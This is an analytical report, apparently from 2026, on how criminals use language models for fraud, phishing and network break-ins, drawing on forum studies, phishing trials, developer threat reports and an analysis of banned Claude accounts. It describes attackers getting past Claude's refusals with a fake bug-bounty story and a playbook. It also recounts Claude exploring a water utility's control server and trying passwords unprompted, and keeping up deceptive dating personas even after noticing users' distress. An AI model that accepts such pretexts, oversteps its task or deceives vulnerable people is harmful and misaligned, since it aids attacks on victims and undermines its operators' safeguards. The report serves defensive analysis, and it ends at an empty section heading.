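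This does not necessarily contradict the Cambridge finding that fraudsters adopted AI more readily than hackers did, because the Dread boards deal with stolen cards, forged documents and laundering, and people who run spam blogs or romance scams mostly gather elsewhere. Mentions are also a poor measure of use. On the board for stolen cards, posts about AI drew twice as many comments as other posts, apparently because the subject was still new there.

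### What changed in 2026

The security company Sophos has studied the forums several times. *At the Moment, Adversaries are Skeptical of AI for Cybercrime* (2023) described criminals who doubted the technology and sometimes worried about using it. A little over a year later, *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* noted only a slight shift. These reports deserve some weight because their findings go against a security company's commercial interest.

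By 2026, AI had become a prominent topic on the forums. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports more offers since January to hire or team up with people who can use it, including specialists in writing prompts. Hughes and colleagues had looked for a market in AI automation services in the 2025 data and found none. In March, someone who had been a forum member for more than four years announced Leak Bazaar, a marketplace for stolen company data that supposedly uses machine learning to discard worthless files and organise the rest. Another seller advertised a new version of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool that criminals often misuse, with a connection to Claude. Sophos thought the connection mainly made the tool more convenient. It didn't verify any of the sellers' claims, and sellers may call old products "AI-enabled" to attract buyers.

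Hughes and colleagues' revision, which adds data up to July 2026, found that forum members began using Claude for coding in large numbers from January, as the legitimate software industry was doing. Most used it to write generic software that any business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others finished projects that nobody would pay for, while prices for freelance programming fell. Members used agents mostly for dull administrative work and running bots. The researchers suggest that AI may eventually affect cybercrime most by causing layoffs that push skilled programmers into it.

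They conclude that, up to mid-2026, AI had caused no major structural disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime. They base this partly on the lack of forum posts about methods that work. They argue that someone with such a method would sell it, teach it or at least boast about it, and that a market would follow. This is convincing for beginners, because most of them can't get far without asking for help, but less convincing for a skilled group that earns more by keeping its method private. One forum member made the same point about AI-generated influencers, saying that the few who succeed have every reason to avoid attention.

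A fall in discussion is also hard to interpret. Threads about automated article writing became less common, which Hughes and colleagues take as a sign that the practice had matured and people no longer needed advice. Threads about criminal chatbots became less common too, but they take this as a sign of failure. The content of the threads supports each interpretation, but the counts alone could not show whether a practice had matured or failed. If a capable group adopted agents for break-ins and told nobody, the forums would look the same as if it had never adopted them.

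A few such groups could do serious damage without changing what thousands of other criminals talk about. Forum members' accounts of AI-assisted break-ins are often second-hand. In one thread that Sophos reproduces, a forum's administrator described how an attacker had used Claude against Mexican government networks, and the other members discussed it as news.

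## Phishing and online fraud

Most of the work in a fraud is writing to people, which language models do well. Phishing may take only one message, but a romance or investment scam can take weeks. The scammers have to find targets, write in their language, keep track of what an invented person has already told them, and put up a website that shows fake profits. The forum members who tried AI for fraud seem to have been mostly small operators, but model developers' records show some much larger ones.

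### Inside a scam network's ChatGPT accounts

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes a network that very likely operated from Cambodia, probably around Poipet. The city is known for compounds where criminal groups make trafficked workers run scams. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the first lead. The network ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and its members also posed as police officers collecting fines. They often combined these scams, for example by starting a romance and then bringing up gold trading.

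OpenAI divides a scam into the ping (making contact), the zing (stirring up emotion) and the sting (taking the money). For the ping, scammers used ChatGPT to research material for dating profiles, create social media posts, and write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram. For the zing, they promised guaranteed returns, declared love, asked for secrecy or warned that a bonus was about to expire. For the sting, they told victims to pay a deposit, a fee or an invented fine, and to send a screenshot of the transfer as proof. They also generated pictures to support their stories, including passports, legal notices and a cryptocurrency trading screen.

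The network's staff also used ChatGPT to draft internal announcements, translate messages to one another, and keep records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. Other users made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, with flights, meals and visas included. The advertisements suggest that the recruiters still needed people to carry on conversations and couldn't leave them to ChatGPT.

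The scammers' own messages suggest that they contacted hundreds of targets and that some victims lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify the losses.

Earlier cases show similar uses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) includes a likely task scam from Cambodia. In a task scam, criminals offer people pay for simple online jobs and then ask them for money. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (October 2025) covers networks, probably from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation, translation and keeping victims engaged. In its full October report, also called *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI wrote that criminals were fitting AI into their existing ways of working. The Cambodian network, for example, wanted to work more efficiently and make fewer errors.

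OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a fake dating agency in Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia. The agency used both staff who prompted ChatGPT by hand and an automated chatbot, a combination OpenAI called unusual.

### A dating service with 4,700 invented people

The fraud case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved far more automation. An app studio in China, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. About three quarters of the profiles users saw were personas run by Claude. Matches and messages used up an allowance, after which users had to buy coins to continue. The studio was selling the conversations, so it didn't need to persuade anyone to send money to a lover or invest in a fake fund.

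The studio instructed Claude never to admit that a persona was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visitors, and kept a record of users who seemed to doubt that their match was human.

The studio hired gig workers for tasks Claude couldn't do, such as making live video calls and following users on social media, and put their profiles among the fake ones. Even these workers wrote little themselves. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one.

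Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, at least 25,000 people talking to them and about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 messages per person. To match Claude's output, the studio would have needed about 350 people each typing a message every minute for eight hours a day, every day. Anthropic doesn't say how much the users spent.

Claude stayed in character in effectively all of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. In a few cases, including some where users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude still continued the role-play.

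### What happens when researchers send the emails

These cases show what criminals used models for, but not whether the models made anyone more likely to fall for a message. Researchers test this by sending people phishing emails and counting how many click the link.

The largest trial of personalised phishing took place at a university, as part of its security training. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed about 7,700 people. For the personalised emails, software searched the web for each recipient's address and collected the first five results. Open-weight models on the researchers' own computers then turned the results into a profile and wrote an email based on it. The researchers also wrote personalised emails by hand to a random set of recipients.

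The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for personalised emails written by models, and 24.2% for those written by people. The models' personalised emails beat generic ones by a similar margin whether a person or a model had written the generic version, so fluent writing alone seems to have added little.

The models' emails were much less persuasive than those written by people, but they cost only about $0.03 each. A criminal could replace each human-written email with 2.4 model-written ones, for about $0.07, and get the same number of clicks. This only works while there are more people to email, and it ignores the cost of getting the emails delivered. Czybik and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound because they used ordinary downloadable models and did not try to optimise the attack.

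More personal information doesn't always make a phishing email more effective. In the university trial, recipients with a low to medium amount of public information clicked most. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Engineered Persuasion*. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious, and a longer profile gives a model more to get wrong. They asked 180 American workers to judge emails that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had written about their own jobs. The simplest emails mentioned only the workplace, while the most detailed also used the person's name, job title, duties, a coworker and a shared project. Overall, each of the three steps up in detail raised the odds of a participant intending to click by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the simplest emails to the most detailed. The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing, and the study recorded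 what they said they would do rather than whether they clicked.

Other trials have sent the same model-written emails to many recipients. According to Czybik and colleagues, Weinz et al. got click rates above 30% in a study of 36,699 people at several organisations, with the highest rates in smaller companies. Bethany et al. found that a model's emails could match human-written ones at another university. Click rates vary so much between workplaces that comparisons within a trial are more useful than comparisons between trials.

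University staff and students aren't typical fraud victims. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) describes a test on 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Each received one to three AI-written emails, and some volunteers clicked on a link.

### Where Microsoft's 54% probably comes from

The best-known click rate for AI-automated phishing emails is 54%, from the *Digital Defense Report 2025* (Microsoft, 2025). That is 4.5 times the 12% rate for what Microsoft calls "standard attempts". SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* also reports Microsoft's estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

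All these figures match those from a small academic trial, so Microsoft probably took them from there and didn't measure them in its customers' mail. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the final report on the trial. A first version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, came out in December 2024. The trial mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

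Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers stated their affiliation and field of work, and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. An AI tool used these details to find each volunteer online, and the profiles it built were accurate in 88% of cases. The click rate was 12% for ordinary scam emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with some human help.

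If the four groups were about equal, each had around 25 people, so 54% means about 14 people clicked. With so few people, chance alone could move that figure by 20 percentage points either way. The volunteers were expecting personalised email from strangers, which probably raised the rate.

More importantly, the 12% is for generic scam mail. Experts who personalised their emails did exactly as well as the AI. The trial therefore contradicts the headline of PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often*, which adds "than human ones". The 50-fold increase in profit is an estimate for large campaigns and depends heavily on how little a criminal would earn without AI. Heiding and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which phishing was generally unprofitable.

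Microsoft also writes that attacks on login systems rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and suggests that more convincing AI-written lures may be part of the reason. But by its own figures for April to June, more than 97% of these attacks were attempts to guess passwords, which don't involve a lure. Better writing can therefore explain very little of the rise.

### What the FBI counts as AI-related

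The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, where people report online crime to the American authorities. For the first time, it gives separate figures for AI-related complaints. There were 22,364, about 2% of all complaints, with reported losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion total.

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | All reported losses |
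| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.0 billion |
| Tech support | $19 million | $2.1 billion |
| Romance and similar | $19 million | $929 million |
| Phishing and spoofing | $10 million | $216 million |

(In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to transfer money.)

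"AI-related" means only that the complaint mentions AI. A complaint about a fake fund that claimed to trade with AI would count even if the fraudsters had never used a chatbot. The total also includes complaints about cloned voices and faked videos, which come from different technology. It leaves out people who didn't realise that a message they received came from a language model.

The $893 million could exceed the real losses to scams that used AI, because the count can include scams that didn't. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a news report on the figures, is therefore wrong to call it a floor just because so many victims can't recognise AI. The FBI makes a similar mistake when it treats the gap between $632 million and all investment losses as proof that many victims didn't notice the AI. The gap would also exist if most investment scams didn't use AI.

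AI came up in 6% of investment complaints but only 0.4% of phishing complaints. Victims presumably mention AI when they notice it, as in a fake celebrity video or an advertisement for an AI trading product, but a well-written email has no visible sign of it. The figures are therefore weak evidence about language models in particular, and they can't show a trend without counts for earlier years.

### Better messages, more messages or less work

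The trials provide little evidence that models write better phishing emails than skilled people do. The AI's emails did as well as experts' in the small trial and much worse than people's in the large one, although neither trial tested the best models of late 2026. The AI's emails were clearly more effective than generic ones. Personalising an email used to take a person's time, so it made sense mainly for valuable targets, but a model can do it for everyone on a list with little human effort. Much of the apparent gain in success per message therefore comes from saved labour, which lets criminals personalise more emails.

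It is harder to tell whether criminals now send more phishing. Francia and colleagues point out that industry reports count different things, and conclude that they can't reliably show whether phishing is becoming more targeted. In the break-ins Microsoft investigated, phishing fell from 8% of initial access routes in its 2024 financial year to 6% in 2025, while other social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) rose from 8% to 10%. These shares don't show how many phishing messages criminals sent, and Microsoft couldn't identify the route in about a fifth of cases.

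The amount of labour that language models save in long conversations varies a lot. The dating studio replaced the equivalent of hundreds of writers, while the Cambodian network was still recruiting people to chat. One likely reason is that a dull reply on a dating app loses the studio a few coins at worst, while one strange answer, of the kind forum members warned about, can ruin weeks of work on a victim who is about to transfer thousands of dollars. Another possible reason is that compounds can force people to work for very little, so they gain less from saving labour than from translation, which lets the same workers approach victims in languages they don't speak.

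Experienced groups ran both operations. The Cambodian network had payroll records and disciplinary fines, and the dating studio had employees, gig workers and its own payment system. A newcomer could get a chatbot to write equally good messages, but would still have to find a way to collect the money.

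## Ransomware, extortion and break-ins by lone operators, 2025 to early 2026

Breaking into a company's network takes technical skill, while fraud depends mainly on persuasion, so break-ins are a better test of whether a language model can replace that skill. The usual examples are an extortion campaign, a ransomware business, a series of break-ins at Mexican government agencies, and an attack on hundreds of poorly protected firewalls. Each seems to be the work of one person or a small group. Each case's value as evidence depends on what the attacker could already do, what the model supplied, whether the attack worked, and whether anyone besides the publisher has confirmed the account.

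### Extortion through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, an agent for programmers that can write and run code on the user's machine, to steal data from organisations and blackmail them. Anthropic says the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

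Claude helped with nearly every stage of the attacks. It scanned thousands of remote-access gateways and identified vulnerable ones. Inside a network, it collected passwords and advised on how to move between systems. It disguised a tool to evade Microsoft's antivirus software, and tried other disguises when the first ones failed. It then sorted the stolen files and used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand.

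In the ransom notes, the attacker demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. The attacker threatened to publish the data but didn't encrypt anything. Claude also wrote "profit plans" that listed other ways to make money from each theft, such as selling the data or blackmailing the people named in it.

Anthropic uses the case to argue that a complex attack no longer implies a sophisticated attacker. But it says little about what this attacker could do without Claude, and some of the evidence suggests prior experience. The attacker gave Claude a file of standing instructions, with a cover story about authorised security testing, preferred methods of attack and a way of ranking targets. Anthropic's simulated version of the file includes a seven-step checklist for each new network. The file looks like the notes of someone who had broken into networks before, though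 a beginner could have copied it or asked a model to write it. *Cyber Crime at Scale*, a summary of Anthropic's report in the trade magazine Security Management, also concludes that AI helped the attacker more with speed and scale than with knowledge.

Anthropic doesn't say whether any victim paid. It names no victims and cites no outside confirmation, and the ransom note it prints is also simulated. Anthropic may have written "potentially" because it couldn't tell whether every attack had worked.

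### A ransomware seller who relied on Claude

The same report describes a seller based in Britain who had been advertising ransomware on the criminal forums Dread, CryptBB and Nulled since at least January 2025. The ransomware alone cost $400. A kit with a web page for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller described the products as "for educational and research use only".

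Anthropic judged that the seller couldn't write the encryption, evade security software or fix faults without Claude. The ransomware was still capable, according to Anthropic's technical analysis. It encrypted files on the victim's own drives and on shared network drives, and deleted the copies that Windows keeps for recovery. The seller started with basic encryption and added more advanced features through further prompts.

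Anthropic doesn't publish the conversations behind its judgement of the ransomware seller's skill. Its report gives simulated examples of revealing questions, such as how to use Outlook, for North Korean workers who posed as software engineers, but none for the seller.

Heavy reliance on Claude doesn't prove that someone lacks skill. In another case in the report, a Russian-speaking developer knew the inner workings of Windows well but still had Claude write most of the malware. An expert and a novice may ask for the same code, and are more likely to differ in what they ask when it fails. Anthropic presumably saw such questions from the British seller, but outsiders can't check them.

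If Anthropic is right, Claude enabled someone who would otherwise have had to buy ransomware to sell it. That is a large change for one person, but it doesn't necessarily mean more damage, because criminals could already rent ransomware through affiliate programmes. Anthropic also reports no sales figures and no attacks using the seller's product.

### The breach of Mexican government data

In February 2026, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security announced that an attacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government networks. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the first account, reports that the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. The victims Gambit named were the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments, Mexico City's civil registry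 and Monterrey's water utility. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports Gambit's later total of nine agencies, hacked between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, and adds 15.5 million vehicle records to the stolen data. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the tax records can't all belong to different residents.

Gambit found the attacker's conversations with Claude among files left open to the public. The attacker first claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, in which an organisation pays people to report flaws in its systems. When the instructions included deleting logs, Claude objected that legitimate testers document their work rather than hide it. The attacker stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which overcame its objections. Claude still refused some later requests, but according to Gambit it ran thousands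 of commands on government networks.

The attacker also used OpenAI's models. Gambit says the models advised on lateral movement, which logins to use, and the risk of detection. OpenAI told reporters that its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. Dragos, a company that secures industrial systems, helped Gambit investigate the attack on the water utility and examined more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Its report *AI in the Breach* found that OpenAI's models had processed the collected data and written it up in Spanish, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement. The models may have refused openly harmful requests but accepted the data processing because it could look like office work.

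#### An attempt on a water utility's controls

The break-in at the water utility is the best evidence that Claude supplied knowledge the attacker lacked. The attacker, already inside the utility's office network, asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server connecting that network to the systems that monitor and control the water supply. Nobody had told it to look for one, but it recognised the server's importance, read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled a list of likely passwords. It tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

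Claude also wrote the main tool for exploring the network after the break-in, a 17,000-line program with 49 modules that used only publicly known techniques. Dragos thinks Claude cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours, because it could rewrite a tool as soon as something failed. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial systems, so it has a reason to stress the danger to them, but it also says that current models don't give attackers new ways to target industrial equipment.

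#### How skilled the attacker was

The attacker apparently knew little about industrial systems but more about ordinary break-ins. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes how the attacker interrupted and corrected the agent when it went off course. The attacker also kept a folder for each victim, where the agent recorded its findings so that it could resume work later, and connected the agent to a search engine for exposed devices and a database of known flaws. Directing the agent in this way takes some understanding of how a break-in should proceed.

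Later activity looks clumsier. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an April 2026 break-in at a Mexican transport organisation and connects it with the earlier campaign. The attackers tried several times to copy a server's password database and worked through a series of numbered scripts, with later scripts fixing mistakes in earlier ones. Unit 42 infers that a model wrote the fixes. The attackers also made the basic mistake of leaving their own chat interface open to the internet.

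#### The authorities' denials

The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months. The state of Jalisco denied a breach and said that only federal networks had been affected, which conflicts with denials from federal bodies. The tax authority was one of those bodies, according to SC Media. Several other agencies didn't immediately respond. In December, Mexican officials had announced an investigation into breaches at various public institutions, but Claims Journal couldn't establish whether these were the same breaches.

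Gambit also had an interest in a dramatic story. It published its findings on the day it launched publicly and announced $61 million in funding. But Gambit isn't the only source. Anthropic investigated, confirmed that the attacker had got around Claude's safeguards, and banned the accounts. Trend Micro examined data from one of the attacker's exposed servers and found that the campaign had compromised six Mexican government entities between 27 December and 4 January, with successful thefts in some cases. Trend Micro may have read some of the same files as Gambit, but it reached its own conclusions and described a malicious program that earlier reports hadn't covered.

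Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) contrasts these recovered files with Anthropic's November 2025 report on a Chinese espionage campaign, which independent researchers disputed because it included no technical traces they could check. The evidence for the Mexican break-ins is much stronger. But Trend Micro doesn't name the six entities, so its findings don't show whether the tax authority and the electoral institute were among them. It is also unclear what the attacker did with the data. Gambit said the aim was to collect government employees' identities, but didn't know whether anyone had used them.

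### Hundreds of firewalls with weak passwords

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, contains the best evidence about an attacker's limits. FortiGate devices are firewalls, which control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker, probably motivated by money, broke into more than 600 of these firewalls in over 55 countries.

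The attacker's software searched the internet for the pages where administrators log in to manage the firewalls, then tried commonly reused passwords. It got into accounts that required only a password, with no second check such as a code from a phone. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. The settings files on each firewall then gave the attacker more passwords and a description of the network behind it.

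The attacker used at least two commercial models, one to write most of the tools and plans and another for help when stuck inside a particular network. In one case, the attacker submitted the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach more machines. The plans referred to academic research on AI agents for hacking.

AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks, but couldn't adapt an attack when conditions differed from the plan, or work out why it had failed. AWS based this partly on the attacker's own notes, which were on the same open server as the tools. The notes record repeated failures, for example because the victim had already fixed the flaw or the attack didn't work on the victim's operating system. These failures are better evidence of the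 attacker's skill than heavy use of a model, because they show what the attacker couldn't do even with a model's help.

Amazon compares the operation to an assembly line, and says the number and variety of custom tools would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. But the tools weren't very good, and a professional team might have written fewer that worked better. More effort went into formatting the reconnaissance program's output than into the reconnaissance itself, and the program failed on unusual input.

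The figure of 600 devices probably overstates AI's contribution. Trying common passwords on exposed login pages is an old technique, and a low-skill actor could do it with existing software. Some of the devices also belonged to the same organisation, so there were fewer than 600 victims. The models probably helped more after the first login, when the attacker had to sort hundreds of settings files and find a way through unfamiliar networks.

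The attacker got further in some places. Amazon says that several organisations lost complete databases of their users' login credentials, and that the attacker went after backup servers, which is often preparation for ransomware. It doesn't report that the attacker encrypted anything or received a ransom. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* repeats Amazon's findings without adding evidence of its own. Amazon sells some of the security products it recommends in the post, though most of its advice is to take ordinary precautions.

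### Teenagers in Japan

Arrests provide evidence that doesn't depend on companies with a commercial interest. Japanese police have brought cases against teenagers over two break-ins linked to generative AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of published reports, dates the break-in at the internet café operator Kaikatsu Frontier to January 2025 and the one at the phone company Rakuten Mobile to February 2025.

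The database classes AI as an assistant to a human in both cases, and rates the evidence for its use as "suspected", the lowest of three grades. This grade covers cases where the evidence is thin or second-hand, comes from a single secondary source, or rests on the attacker's own claim. The British ransomware seller gets the top grade, "confirmed", because the database accepts a model developer's statement that someone used AI if evidence accompanies it. The grades reflect whether the attacker used AI, not how much it helped.

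The Japanese cases support the claim that young people have used AI in break-ins, but they provide little evidence that AI made those break-ins possible. A suspect's youth doesn't show a lack of skill, since some teenagers program very well. Police can also prove unauthorised access without finding out whether the suspect could have managed it without a chatbot. To show that AI increased a suspect's abilities, they would need evidence of what the suspect could do before, along with the program and the conversations that produced it.

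### Where defences held

The recorded break-ins mostly relied on familiar weaknesses. The extortionist chose targets opportunistically by scanning internet-facing devices. The firewall attacker needed reused passwords, and the Mexican campaign involved searching public-facing servers for known flaws. In some of Trend Micro's cases, the attack stopped after the first break-in because the victim had configured its systems well and the agent couldn't find a route to other machines. The firewall attacker likewise moved on to easier victims. A final assessment of one victim in the attacker's notes describes the most important systems as "well-protected".

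Ordinary precautions worked against these attackers but might not work against a more determined one. Someone with hundreds of other firewalls to try loses almost nothing by giving up on a difficult network. The attackers also used models available by early 2026, and stronger models might have found routes that those missed.

AI also made some familiar defences less useful. Many security products look for known hacking tools, but an agent can write a new script for each task, so there may be no earlier copy to recognise. Attackers can also replace a failed tool quickly. In a separate campaign against Brazilian financial organisations, Unit 42 saw an attacker try nine versions of the same program within two hours, and thinks a model probably helped produce them. After blocking one version, defenders may have only minutes before the next arrives, so they need to notice the intruder's behaviour,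 such as an unusual login or a sudden search of the whole network.

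## What 832 banned Claude accounts were used for

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues analysed 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These accounts give a much broader view of the help attackers usually want than case studies of break-ins, which show only what a few attackers did with a model. They found that the share of accounts posing a medium or higher risk rose from 33% to 56% within the year, and that a person's skill had little to do with how risky their account was. Both results depend on how Anthropic chose the accounts and what it counted as risk.

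### From banned account to ATT&CK profile

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. For each account, the team summarised what it had done, identified the attack techniques in the summary and matched them to entries in ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

The team seems to have counted each technique roughly once per account as an observation, since there are about 17 observations per account and the median account used 16 different techniques. An observation is therefore different from an attack or a single request. One program can use several techniques. For example, a password stealer that disguises its code, disables antivirus software, searches the disk and sends off what it finds uses at least four. Guru and colleagues write that, five years ago, using 16 techniques might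 have suggested a well-resourced and mature operation. That comparison slightly overstates these users' abilities, because asking Claude for help with a technique is much easier than using it successfully on a victim.

The 832 accounts are neither a random sample nor a complete count, and the study doesn't report how many banned accounts it left out for lack of detail. Anthropic (2026) reports 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025, but that total covers every kind of violation, so it can't be used to estimate what share of the cybercriminals on Claude the study covers.

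The need for detail probably also affected which accounts were included. About 80% of the 832 had misused Claude Code. A Claude Code session can include commands, files and error messages, which give an investigator far more evidence than a short chat does. The share of all criminals using Claude who misuse Claude Code could therefore be well below 80%, though agents clearly weren't rare.

### Mostly malware, seldom lateral movement

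Most accounts used Claude to prepare for an attack, and few used it to move around inside a victim's network.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Developing attack capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | 55% |
| Running malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30% |
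| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Of the 574 accounts in the first row, 560 worked on malware. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement. Lateral movement, gaining extra rights on a system, copying data out and causing damage together made up just 8.7% of all observations. Attacks on cloud services and on Active Directory, the system that manages logins in many company networks, were also less common than Guru and colleagues would expect from real break-ins.

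They conclude that attackers use models less once they are inside a network and have to adapt to what they find. This is plausible, but the pattern could have other causes. Many people who write malware never get into a company's network, and those who do can use existing tools to move around it. Use of models inside a network is also harder to detect, because a request to log in to another machine and list its users looks like ordinary IT work, while a request for a password stealer is plainly suspicious.

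The sample also provides little evidence about fraud, because Anthropic selected accounts that broke its rules on cyber misuse. The company treats scams as a separate area in its September report, so an operation like the dating-app studio would presumably not be in the data.

### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave every account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It has three components:

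- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clear the person's malicious intent is, how skilled they seem, what other threat intelligence suggests about them and how they try to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how capable Claude is of providing the harmful help, and how the person uses it. Claude Code and access with an API key get the most points because they make it easier to automate an attack.
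- Impact (up to 30 points) covers the actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's safety classifiers and investigators.

The total places the account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

Guru and colleagues add the components of cyber risk to decide which accounts deserve defenders' attention, whereas traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks an essential ingredient fails, and a zero in any component makes the product zero. One of their examples is a beginner who experiments with an agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. A multiplied score would be zero because the beginner had no malicious intent, even though the exploit would still exist.

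An invented example shows how much the choice matters. The last column gives each product as a percentage of the highest possible product (35 × 35 × 30).

| Invented account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware writer with no known victims | 30 | 32 | 2 | 64 | 5 |
| Beginner with an accidental exploit | 2 | 33 | 20 | 55 | 4 |
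| Thief with middling scores throughout | 18 | 18 | 15 | 51 | 13 |

The thief ranks last under addition but first, by a wide margin, under multiplication. Addition is the better rule for a team that wants to stop malware before anyone uses it, since it ranks the malware writer first. But someone who wants to know how much crime Claude makes possible should probably worry most about the thief. Guru and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of their choice, which is that the scores measure how concerning a case of misuse is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

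### Why the scores rose

The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making it easier for attackers to carry out increasingly sophisticated operations.

Nearly all of the rise must have been from low to medium. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of security incidents, includes an earlier version of the data with 793 accounts. Fewer than 1% of those accounts, at most seven, were in the high or critical tiers. The average score in the full dataset was 46.8. Because almost all accounts were in the bottom two tiers, scores are probably most concentrated around the border between low and medium, so a few extra points can move many accounts from one tier to the other.

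The techniques changed little compared with the jump in risk scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Help with finding accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and help with automated data theft by 6.2%, while help with capability development fell by 12% and help with phishing by 8.6%. These changes fit the claim that attackers are using Claude later in the attack.

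Guru and colleagues say the growth was concentrated among accounts that used Claude for activities such as lateral movement, stealing stored passwords and planting web shells, which let an intruder control a web server remotely. Lateral movement alone can't explain the growth. Only 54 accounts used Claude for it all year, while the second half of the year had about 94 more accounts at medium or higher than the first, assuming each half had the same number of accounts in total.

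Part of the rise may come from better detection, as Guru and colleagues accept. According to Verizon's description of the scoring, the number of detection hits is one of the signals Anthropic uses to rate risk. If Anthropic added detectors during the year, the same behaviour could have set off more of them and received a higher score.

Enforcement was changing fast. Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 bans for all reasons in the first half of 2025, less than half the number for the following six months. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. These totals include many violations unrelated to hacking, and the last covers a period that extends past the end of the study, so they don't show how much cyber detection improved. But the increase makes it hard to assume that Anthropic monitored its users the same way throughout the study.

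Claude also improved during the year. The vulnerability component measures what the model can do, so an attacker who made the same request in both halves of the year might have scored higher the second time. The higher score would be correct in one sense, since a better model gives more help, but it would reflect a change in Claude rather than in the attacker.

Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by rescoring records from both halves with the same detectors, without telling the graders which half each record came from. Next year's figures won't do this, because Anthropic has since expanded its detectors to catch the techniques that go with high scores. It will probably find more high-scoring accounts even if criminals change nothing. The sample also can't support Guru and colleagues' claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing, since an account's inclusion depended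 on how much detail Anthropic had about it.

It is easy to read too much into the small changes in technique. Phishing fell, but in the version of the data that Verizon analysed, it was still the most common kind of help with getting into a victim's systems. This weakens the suggestion by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), that the fall reflects a move to more significant uses.

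### Does skill still matter?

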